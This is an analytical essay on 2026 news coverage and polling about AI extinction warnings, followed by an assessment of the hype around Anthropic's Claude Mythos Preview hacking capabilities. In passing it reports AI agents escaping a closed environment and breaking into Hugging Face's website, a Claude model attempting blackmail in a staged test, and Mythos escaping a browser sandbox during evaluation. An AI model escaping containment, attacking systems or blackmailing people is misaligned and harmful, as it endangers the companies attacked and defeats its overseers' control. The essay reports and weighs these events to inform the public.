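On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think AI could kill everyone before the decade is over. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build an AI that could improve itself. Forlini (2026) reported in a Fortune commentary, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, that the post had over 150 million views by 10 September. Coxon gave interviews on the day he posted, and the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously.

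Coxon's claim was partly about what other people believed. One of them, Anthropic's head of alignment (the field of making AI models behave as people intend), soon reposted the message and called it correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. In the same week, OpenAI's head of research published a blog post about his concerns for humanity.

Researchers had issued similar warnings for years without reaching so many people. Forlini and her editor thought this one spread because in July OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) had escaped a closed environment and hacked the website of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. People could now point to something an AI had done that would be a crime if a person did it. Forlini also mentioned growing anger about data centres and worries about jobs. She wrote that this was the first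 warning to reach her group chat with reporters who don't cover technology, one of whom asked what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published a long essay calling on the leading American AI companies to cooperate in slowing down. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. On 14 September Savannah Guthrie opened NBC's *Today* programme with "Doomsday warning!" and told viewers that the country's leading developers were saying "humanity itself is at risk". She asked Josh Tyrangiel, a journalist at The Atlantic, how worried people should be, and he replied "Extremely worried". The next evening David Muir began ABC's *World News Tonight* with President Trump's response. Trump had called the warnings a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a president with a high IQ.

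Some details changed in the coverage. Fortune reported in its headline that Coxon claimed AI could kill us all by 2030, but the post described what the builders of AI believe. Muir attributed the estimate of more than 10% to "a former AI researcher", while Forlini attributed it to Anthropic's head of alignment, who still worked there. Unless Coxon gave the same figure elsewhere, ABC made the warning sound weaker than it was, because viewers may discount someone who has left a company more readily than someone still responsible for its safety research. CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) kept the attribution clear in its headline, but its summary led with Coxon's remark that the development of AI "doesn't look that different" from *Terminator*.

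### Criticism of the coverage

Conservative and progressive critics both disliked the coverage. Fox News' column *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026) accused the other networks of wanting to frighten viewers with "Forecasts, not facts" and compared Muir's delivery to a news clip in a disaster film.

The technology writer Karl Bode attacked the press from the left in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026), arguing that the industry had persuaded reporters to repeat claims for which Coxon and others had offered "zero evidence". Like earlier critics, he considered such warnings a form of marketing and a way to get protectionist laws passed. He thought they also distract the public from political corruption and from harms such as pollution and damage to workers. He complained that The New York Times had presented Coxon as a brave whistleblower who would "change everything", and pointed out that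 Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months.

Bode's complaint about evidence is fair, and people who take the risk more seriously than he does have made it too. Forlini called Coxon's post vague and noted that he had shared no emails, named no dangerous project and proposed no law. Taylor Lorenz, another technology journalist, accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". But Bode also wrote that Coxon's main concern was software that had "gone sentient", and that the press had told the public that software had gained human-level awareness. The passages of Coxon's post that Forlini quotes are about what AI might do and how companies behave, and they don't mention sentience. The broadcasts that Fox News quotes don't mention it either, and a machine would not need to be conscious to break into a website.

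The Fox News column is right that extinction within a decade is a forecast, but the networks also reported things that had already happened. Tyrangiel described on NBC how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and the heads of competing companies had asked for their own industry to slow down. According to Bode, Fox itself interviewed Coxon towards the end of the month, and he praised Trump's skill at making deals.

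There is a good case that the story deserved to lead the news. If an aircraft manufacturer's head of safety said its next plane had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone on board, editors would report it without waiting for proof. Who said it and how much was at stake would make it news, even if it later proved wrong. The president's rejection of the warning also made it a political story. But "Doomsday warning!" was still an inexcusable opening line, because the 10% was one expert's judgement rather than a measurement. Broadcasters could have explained this in a sentence and then asked what the estimate was based on.

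### The baseline from 2023

Americans had seen similar coverage before. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the Statement on AI Risk. The one-sentence statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists and executives signed it, including Altman, Amodei and Geoffrey Hinton, and newspapers around the world reported it.

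In a poll of voters for the AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. 76% thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, including 78% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats. But it's easy to agree that a terrible outcome is worth preventing, particularly in a survey, where agreeing commits people to nothing. The 70% figure is therefore weak evidence of how frightened they were.

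Another question is more useful because pollsters have repeated it. On 3 April 2023, shortly after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would "cause the end of the human race", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. On 20 November, nearly six months after the Statement on AI Risk, YouGov put the same question to 1,989 adults, and the figure was 43%. The share in the least concerned group had risen from 17% to 23%. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that the figure was 36% in a survey of 1,110 adults about a year later, which used nearly the same wording.

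Concern therefore fell a little during the first big wave of extinction headlines, and had probably fallen further by the end of 2024. Perhaps it would have fallen faster without the headlines, or perhaps the public was unusually anxious when the April poll was taken, just after the pause letter. Either way, if alarming coverage reliably raised fear of extinction and kept it high, the later figures should have been higher.

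Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked the broader question of whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. In the United States, the share who were more concerned was 38% in December 2022, 52% in the summer of 2023 and 50% in June 2025. Nearly all of the increase came within nine months of ChatGPT's release, and the share then hardly changed for two years. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, the median share was 34%. Americans and Italians were the most worried, at 50%, and South Koreans were among the least, at 16%. The American figure is consistent with the gloomier tone of the North American press, but these countries also differ in many other ways, including their economies and how much people trust their governments to regulate AI.

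### One poll and several headlines

The poll that attracted the most attention in September 2026 came from Politico. Public First, a London polling company, surveyed American adults online from 13 to 15 September, as the slowdown story was reaching television. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), a report from the Turkish news agency Anadolu, gives the sample as 2,064 people and the margin of error as 2.2 percentage points.

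Anadolu wrote that "about two-thirds" of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In its own breakdown, 17% called this "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one, a total of 63%. Two-thirds is about 67%, which is outside the margin of error. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (2026) gave the correct total.

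The choice of verb changed the story more than the rounding did. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described people who saw a risk as fearing it. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), published on the technology site Futurism, described them as terrified. Public First had asked people to judge how large a risk was, and someone can consider a risk moderate without feeling terrified. The majority also depends on including people who chose "moderate". Without them, the figure is 37% who saw a significant risk or thought disaster almost certain, compared with 22% who saw very little risk or none.

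"Almost certain" is also hard to interpret. According to the reports, the question was whether AI *could* destroy humanity, so some of the 17% may not have meant that it will. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments have the same ambiguity.

Public First also asked why AI leaders warn of extinction. About half of respondents thought the leaders believe what they are saying, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make AI products seem more powerful. People can accept that executives are sincerely worried and still think them wrong or untrustworthy, so these results do not show, as Landymore concluded, that the public "is buying what AI leaders are saying". In another national poll that month, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

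### How wording changes the result

Quinnipiac University released the other poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on 30 September. It found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". This was ten points more than Politico's figure and 27 points more than YouGov's from April 2023. The difference may not reflect a trend, because Quinnipiac's wording is very easy to agree with. A person can be somewhat concerned about a possible threat to survival while thinking that humanity will almost certainly survive.

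Two polls from the spring of 2023 show how much the wording of a question matters. YouGov found that 46% of adults were concerned about AI ending the human race. Eleven days later, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group, asked 2,444 American adults how likely they thought AI was to cause human extinction. It estimated that 9% considered this at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within 50 years. When people had to name the most likely cause of extinction, only about 4% chose AI, fewer than chose any of the four other specific threats listed. The gap reflects the different questions, not a drop in concern over eleven days. People can be concerned because they expect a disaster, or because they find the idea dreadful even though they think it very unlikely.

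People may also report concern about human extinction almost regardless of the cause. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found that 41% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, though the pollster did not name AI. Three months before Coxon's post, the American magazine The Argument polled 3,008 voters and found that about a quarter thought AI was likely to cause human extinction.

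| When | What pollsters asked Americans | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 (YouGov) | How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| 14 April 2023 (Rethink Priorities) | How likely is extinction from AI within ten years? | 9% at least moderately likely |
| By March 2026 (YouGov) | How concerned are you that a technology will end the human race? | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
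| 29 May to 3 June 2026 (The Argument) | How likely is extinction from AI? | About a quarter likely |
| 13 to 15 September 2026 (Public First for Politico) | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 63% at least moderate |
| Released 30 September 2026 (Quinnipiac University) | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

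The table paraphrases the questions, but the original questions also differ, so comparing their results can mislead. Depending on which figures are compared, fear could appear to have risen eightfold (the 9% and the 73%) or halved (the 46% and The Argument's figure).

The list of possible answers can matter as much as the question. Public First asked people to choose between pausing development, because AI is already "good enough", and continuing to build more advanced systems for their benefits. 48% chose a pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, likewise reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Many of the people who chose a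 pause in the Public First poll would presumably have chosen a slowdown if the pollster had offered one.

Campaign groups sometimes write poll questions that suggest the alarming answer. In September 2025, the polling company Bullfinch Group questioned 2,000 adults for the progressive group Demand Progress, and 63% believed that people could soon use AI in dangerous ways (*2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults*). The question gave examples, including biological and nuclear weapons and "blackmailing users". Newspapers had reported four months earlier that a Claude model tried blackmail in a staged test at a fictional company, but the question introduced the idea to respondents who had never heard of the test. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns about AI risks, found that half of Americans thought advanced AI very likely to cause significant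 harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". That condition accounts for much of the result, since most people would also expect harm from an aeroplane built without proper safeguards.

### What changed and when

Pollsters can measure a trend only by repeating a question in the same words. Quinnipiac has asked three times whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives.

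| Question | Earlier result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University) | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42% in 2023 | 61% in 2026 |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45% in 2023 | 44% in 2026 |
| Confident that AI will act in the public interest, Democrats (Rutgers University) | 56% in late 2024 | 44% in August 2026 |
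| Confident that AI will act in the public interest, Republicans (Rutgers University) | 45% in late 2024 | 56% in August 2026 |

The share of people who told Quinnipiac they expect AI to harm them in daily life rose from 44% to 55% in the year before the September warnings, then stopped rising. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) called this "an 11% increase", but it is a rise of 11 percentage points, or 25%. *Public anxiety surges as AI integration outpaces trust* reported that the March poll reached 1,397 adults by telephone and had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September sample was about as large, the true change since March was probably between a fall of seven points and a rise of three. A month of extinction headlines did not make many more people expect AI to harm them in daily life.

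That isn't surprising, because extinction is not a day-to-day harm. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments similarly found that headlines about catastrophe had little consistent effect on how people saw immediate harms. The September coverage may have made people more worried about human survival without changing what they thought about chatbots in schools. But Quinnipiac's release gives no earlier figure for its question on survival, so we can't tell from the 73% whether that worry rose.

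After weeks of news about rogue agents, Quinnipiac also asked which danger concerned people more. 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose AI agents that act by themselves. Either the coverage had less influence than its critics feared, or even more people would have chosen misuse before it. CBS News found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but someone can worry about this and still consider misuse the greater danger.

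YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provides the strongest sign of a long-term increase. Concern rose by 19 points among liberals between 2023 and 2026 and was flat among conservatives. If liberals are about a quarter of American adults and nobody else changed, this would raise the national figure by only about five points. The latest figures for both groups are well above the 36% of all adults who were concerned in late 2024, which suggests that concern fell and then rose again.

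YouGov's summary does not date the interviews, so its figures can't be placed before or after Coxon's post. Other surveys show that opinion had begun to sour before the post, so the public was already wary when it saw "Doomsday warning!" in September. Gallup and Bentley University had already reported that Americans cooled towards AI in 2026 after two years of improving attitudes, with the sharpest change among young adults (Gallup, 2026). In March, CBS News (2026) found that more people wanted government to restrict AI than to promote it. In April, Balara (2026) reported for Fox News that voters thought, by 56% to 21%, that AI hurt American job creation and, by 63% to 13%, that it hurt privacy.

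Some polls suggest that concern about AI rose in September. An Economist/YouGov survey from 18 to 21 September, published as *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), found that 53% of Democrats considered the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. In Britain, YouGov asked on 10 September, two days after Coxon's post, whether AI ending all human life was a realistic prospect. *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* then described the public's mood "following a series of warnings" that week. Some increase in mid-September is therefore plausible in both countries, but its size and whether it lasted into the winter are much less clear. According to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, half of the British public still used AI every week.

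In a September survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported these figures for the AP in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Labow (2026), writing for the pollsters in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that eight in ten adults thought the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control. But about as many wanted the government to protect workers. A truck driver from Minnesota told the AP that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

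### Why a rise would not prove that coverage caused it

If a pollster had asked the same question on 7 and 21 September and found concern about extinction ten points higher on the second date, press coverage would be an obvious possible cause. It would not be the only one, because several other things also changed between those dates.

The main difficulty in attributing fear to the coverage is that some of the bad news was true. Software agents had broken into a real company's website, and on 16 September The Express Tribune reported that OpenAI's agents had been probing Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the attack. Most people could have learned of this only through the news, so coverage must have played some part in any worry it caused. But critics of alarmist journalism think the tone and volume of the reporting frightened people more than the facts alone would have. A calm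 report that AI agents had escaped and attacked a company might have worried viewers as much as Guthrie's opening line. Comparing polls from before and after can't separate the effect of the facts from that of the drama, because everyone received both together.

People's experience of AI also changed. Using it could reassure or alarm them, and surveys conflict on which is more common. In an earlier YouGov survey on nine possible causes of human extinction, 63% of people who used AI tools fairly or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), based on more than 10,000 Americans, the most frequent users had highly positive opinions of the technology. Both findings can be true, since people may worry about where AI is heading for the same reason they are impressed by it. The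 frequent users in the two surveys may also differ, because Civiqs ran its survey later, when many more people had tried a chatbot. AI use has grown. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reported that the share of Americans using AI for research rose from 37% to more than half in the year before March 2026.

Fear for jobs had been building for longer than fear of extinction. In a Quinnipiac University poll in March, 70% of Americans said AI would reduce the number of jobs. In a CBS News poll from 13 to 15 May, 78% said AI companies were trying to replace human workers. The same share said the companies wanted more power for themselves, although 71% said they were also trying to make scientific and medical advances. Local disputes over data centres added to the ill feeling. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found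 that 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them. Someone who is angry about a data centre or a redundancy may answer every question about AI more gloomily, including one about extinction.

Politics probably explains more of the long-term change than any of these. In 2023 the two parties hardly differed on whether AI threatened humanity. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans have since swapped places on whether AI can be trusted to act in the public interest, while overall confidence has stayed at about 46%. On unfamiliar subjects, people often adopt the views of politicians they like. A Republican president has championed AI and dismissed warnings about it, which gives his supporters reason to worry less about AI and his opponents reason to worry more.

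Over the same three years of AI news, only liberals became more worried about extinction while conservatives did not, so alarming coverage can't simply have made everyone more afraid. Different news habits might explain this if left-wing outlets had written more about extinction, but Allaham and colleagues found that right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk in a larger share of their stories about harm, based on American articles up to October 2024. That may have changed since then, and people's reaction to a story also depends on whom it seems to blame.

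The party divide is also fairly small. In the Politico poll, 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris voters. Rutgers found that 57% of Republicans and 62% of Democrats wanted strict regulation. Trump's "hoax" reply had at most partly persuaded his own side, but it had little time to do so, because Public First finished its interviews on the day ABC reported the reply.

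The public can also influence the press. Editors cover what they think worries their audience. Pollsters ask about what is in the news, so a burst of coverage leads to more polls, which newspapers then report. By 18 September, "The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI" was itself an alarming headline about AI, and readers who had not been especially afraid learned from it that most Americans supposedly were.

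Studies that follow the same people over time avoid some of these problems. The panel study by Brewer and colleagues linked the use of technology news to later changes in support for AI. This is better evidence than two separate polls because it connects the change to the people who had used the news, but it doesn't establish whether the news changed their minds.

A stronger test would have been possible in September if a pollster had been asking a few hundred people the same question every day since August. Comparing answers from just before and just after 8 September would have been a natural experiment, since people interviewed on the 7th and the 9th should differ in little except what they had just heard. Later answers would have shown whether worry faded once the networks stopped covering the story. The pollster could also have asked whether each person had heard of Coxon, the Hugging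 Face attack or both, which would help to separate the effect of the warning from that of the incident.

Such a survey should include a question about AI's importance, because agenda-setting research suggests that heavy coverage mainly changes which issues people consider pressing. In The Argument's poll in early June, only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, although about a quarter thought it likely to cause human extinction. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, a contributor to the magazine, said in a discussion of those results that he worried it would take a crisis to make AI matter more to voters.

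## Was the alarm about Claude Mythos Preview justified?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not offer its newest model to the public because it was so good at finding and attacking weaknesses in software. Within hours, people were comparing the decision to OpenAI's holding back GPT-2 seven years earlier. But this time outsiders could check much of the warning. A British government institute tested the model that month, independent researchers reviewed the public evidence in June, and by December rival models had passed a harder test.

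### What Anthropic announced

To break into a program, an attacker has to find a flaw in it, called a vulnerability, and then write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw. In its main announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including at least one in each major operating system and browser. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, perhaps including some less committed to safety. It warned that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

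Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to repair flaws before attackers could find them. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped to release models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

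The company also withheld most of its evidence. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, a technical post from the same day, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explained that over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. For some flaws, they published a cryptographic hash of their report, a digital fingerprint that would later prove they had written it by April. They acknowledged that withholding the details made some of their claims difficult to verify.

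The evidence Anthropic did publish was strongest on Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, had found flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. In Anthropic's tests, Opus turned these flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

Staff also asked the model to search widely used software for new flaws, then left it to work alone. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000. One run found a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. To trigger the crash, a number in the attacker's message had to pass two checks, one for being lower than one value and one for being higher than another. No number should have passed both, but OpenBSD compared the numbers incorrectly when they were very far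 apart, so an attacker could choose one that did.

The announcement gave three examples of what Mythos Preview had found, and none of them would let a stranger take over a distant computer. The OpenBSD flaw could only crash a machine. The Linux attack gave full control to someone who already had an ordinary account. The third flaw was in FFmpeg, a program that processes video, and automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. The announcement left out that Carlini and colleagues judged this flaw not critical and hard to exploit. Their post also described a more serious attack, which gave people without an account complete control of a server running the FreeBSD operating system.

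The announcement also called the thousands of flaws high-severity, whereas Carlini and colleagues wrote in the technical post that they could not be certain of this. Contractors had checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them, and the team extrapolated from those results. In a headline, the technology site Tom's Hardware called Mythos "a sales pitch" and complained that the claim relied on "just 198 manual reviews".

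Anthropic sent the flaws that looked most severe for review first, so the 198 reviewed were not a random sample, and the model's ratings of the rest may be less reliable. A random sample of that size would have been large enough, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. Journalists dropped most of the qualifications in the GPT-2 and blackmail test stories, but in this case Anthropic itself left out an important one.

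### Bankers, officials and columnists

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of some of America's largest banks to warn them about the model. According to OODA Loop, the chief executives of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo attended. JPMorganChase's Jamie Dimon, whose bank was already one of Anthropic's partners, could not attend.

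Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) explained that many of the bankers were already in Washington for another meeting, though its headline might make readers imagine them rushing there. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) had a calmer headline. It also quoted Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, who confirmed the meeting on the record and said it was meant to make sure the banks knew about the risks.

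The meeting made the warning look more credible but did not independently confirm it. Anthropic had been discussing the model with American officials, who were probably relying largely on the company's account that day. The attention also brought Anthropic influence. The Observer's *Anthropic's Mythos AI heralds a new era of cybersecurity* (2026) reported that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had invited the company's head to a meeting, apparently about government use of Mythos.

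Some commentators went well beyond what Anthropic had claimed. In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, Newport quotes a New York Times column by Thomas Friedman, who called the decision to withhold the model a "terrifying warning sign". Friedman wrote that if such a tool became widely available, every criminal, terrorist organisation and country could hack any major infrastructure system. But Anthropic had claimed only that its model found flaws in every major operating system, and a flaw in an operating system does not let an attacker into any infrastructure system they choose. Newport also quotes a headline about whether Mythos was an "AI nightmare waiting to happen".

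The technology site Futurism ran Tangermann's *Top Security Experts Alarmed by Power of Anthropic's New Hacker AI* with a photo caption that described only Anthropic's own researchers as alarmed. The developer Simon Willison chose a better title for his blog post, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). It is long, but readers can see what Anthropic did and that the judgement is one person's opinion.

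### The sceptics' case, point by point

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, replied the next day in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He accepted that the model showed a need for better regulation and security, but wrote, "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played". Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, concluded a week later that people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone independent had verified them.

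Marcus objected that Anthropic had made its test too easy by turning off the sandbox, the barrier that stops a hijacked web page from reaching the rest of the computer. In *Claude Mythos "Zero-Days"*, the blogger Soutar added that the testers had given the model 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 had already found in Firefox. *Claude Mythos* (2026), a podcast from the software company Automox, reported that the model's success rate fell from 72.4% to 4.4% when bugs it had been given were excluded.

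These conditions make the count of 181 exploits a poor measure of how often Mythos Preview could attack a real browser, but they do not explain why it did so much better than Opus 4.6 on the same task. Carlini and colleagues also described one browser attack in which Mythos Preview combined four flaws and escaped the sandbox, though outsiders could not check this at the time.

The UK AI Security Institute soon ran a more realistic test, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The test used a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles.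 No model could solve any of these before April 2025.

But AISI had built the network with vulnerabilities, nobody was defending it, and the test didn't penalise the model for setting off alarms. The institute therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. It concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. That is a much narrower ability than Friedman feared, but many real organisations have such networks.

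Newport mainly argued that none of this was new. In a 2024 study, GPT-4 had exploited 87% of the known vulnerabilities that researchers gave it. Anthropic had already reported that Opus 4.6 found more than 500 unknown ones. Newport also cited the chief executive of Hugging Face and the security researcher Stanislav Fort, who had each found that small, cheap models could detect the same flaws as Mythos.

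A reader pointed out in the comments that these were the same experiment, by Fort's company AISLE. The testers had given the small models the faulty piece of code directly, often with hints about what to look for, which made the mistake much easier to spot. AISLE itself had warned that the models would do no better, and possibly worse, if they had to search a whole program unaided.

The sceptics had better evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It found that, after the announcement, the number of serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use, so they were also searching much harder. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the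 same flaws.

Mythos Preview had modest results on curl, heavily audited software for transferring data. Curl's maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was significantly better than earlier tools. But curl may have had few flaws left for any model to find, which weakens this evidence. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model was probably better at judging which ones mattered and raised fewer false alarms.

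The sceptics were therefore largely right to doubt that Mythos Preview was a leap forward in finding flaws, but Anthropic had been more worried about the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine them into complete attacks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives this ability as a main reason for the restricted release. Anthropic had nonetheless put its claim about the thousands of flaws near the top of its April announcement, so critics understandably attacked that claim.

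Marcus and Newport also considered the improvement incremental. Newport pointed to a well-known security benchmark on which Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. Epoch AI later used a corrected score of 74% for Opus, which narrows the gap. But it also judged that the benchmark was close to its ceiling, and a test on which both models score near the maximum cannot show a large difference between them.

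Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of them about writing exploits, and estimated that Mythos Preview could do in April what the trend since early 2025 would have predicted for about November. That is a lead of seven months, though the true lead was probably between three and 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the same trend.

Some people thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good because they had seen results from an early version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's partners had received a stronger version. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version completed AISI's company network test in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it in three. The newer version was also the first model to complete a test on a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too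 few to rank models with confidence, so Epoch AI's broader comparison is better evidence that the jump in capability was real.

Other critics doubted the "thousands" of flaws because they could find hardly any in public records. Live in the Future reported that in an early count, the security firm VulnCheck could trace only one recorded vulnerability to Project Glasswing. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, on the security blog flyingpenguin, noted that the model's 244-page system card gave no count of the vulnerabilities. By 9 November VulnCheck credited Anthropic with 442, so the early count was low mostly because it was made too soon. The later total is still well short of thousands, but public records lag behind discoveries, and companies that use the model on their own software may not credit Anthropic.

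David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, raised a more practical objection. He told Fortune (2026), "We've never had a problem finding vulnerabilities," and said that companies already had many they didn't fix. He was right that repair is the bottleneck, but this makes the warning more serious. If known flaws often go unfixed, a model that can cheaply turn them into working attacks makes them more dangerous, even if it never finds a new one.

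Newport also quoted Bruce Schneier, a security expert, who wrote that "You don't need Mythos to find the vulnerabilities they found". But Schneier did not think the warning was a stunt. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, he called holding the model back "evidence of seriousness". He was troubled that a private company had decided alone whose software to defend first, while the people who depend on hospitals or power grids had no say.

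### What happened after April

Anthropic kept models of this class from the general public for two months. According to the unofficial site mythos.one, it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with safeguards that pass high-risk requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards in some areas, to trusted partners. The commercial release in June was consistent with the earlier warning, because Anthropic had announced in April that it wanted to release such models once it had developed safeguards. This does not establish whether the safeguards were good enough.

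In July OpenAI's agents broke into the website of Hugging Face, whose chief executive had promoted the claim that small models could match much of what Mythos did. The attack showed that AI could break into a real company, but it did not involve Mythos and does not disprove the claim about small models.

Recorded software flaws also rose sharply. VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for the year by 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025, according to *100.000 CVEs* (2026), a report from the German AI site KIberblick. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the surge to people searching for flaws with AI. Schneier wrote of the rising numbers, "It is a new world out there" (*AI Vulnerability Finding*, 2026). The 442 flaws credited to Anthropic are about 0.5% of the total, so the surge is evidence about AI in general, and very little of it can be traced directly to Mythos Preview.

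A recorded flaw harms nobody until somebody exploits it. VulnCheck found that attackers were exploiting a steady share of recorded flaws, about 1.4%. If that share stays the same while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too, from about 670 of 48,150 to about 1,400 of 100,222.

Other counts show smaller increases. Martin Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reported that additions to the American government's list of flaws known to have been used in attacks had grown by 37%, while published flaws had grown by 105%. Greig (2026) reported for the security news site The Record that Google had recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a rise of about two-thirds in the monthly rate.

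All three counts suggest that attacks increased, but not nearly enough to be a catastrophe. They don't measure how much AI contributed. Google's researchers thought attackers might be using AI to work out which flaw each new patch repairs, then attacking organisations that haven't installed the patch. Carlini and colleagues had described this use of Mythos Preview in April. In July, a VulnCheck researcher said in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) that AI was so far helping people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them.

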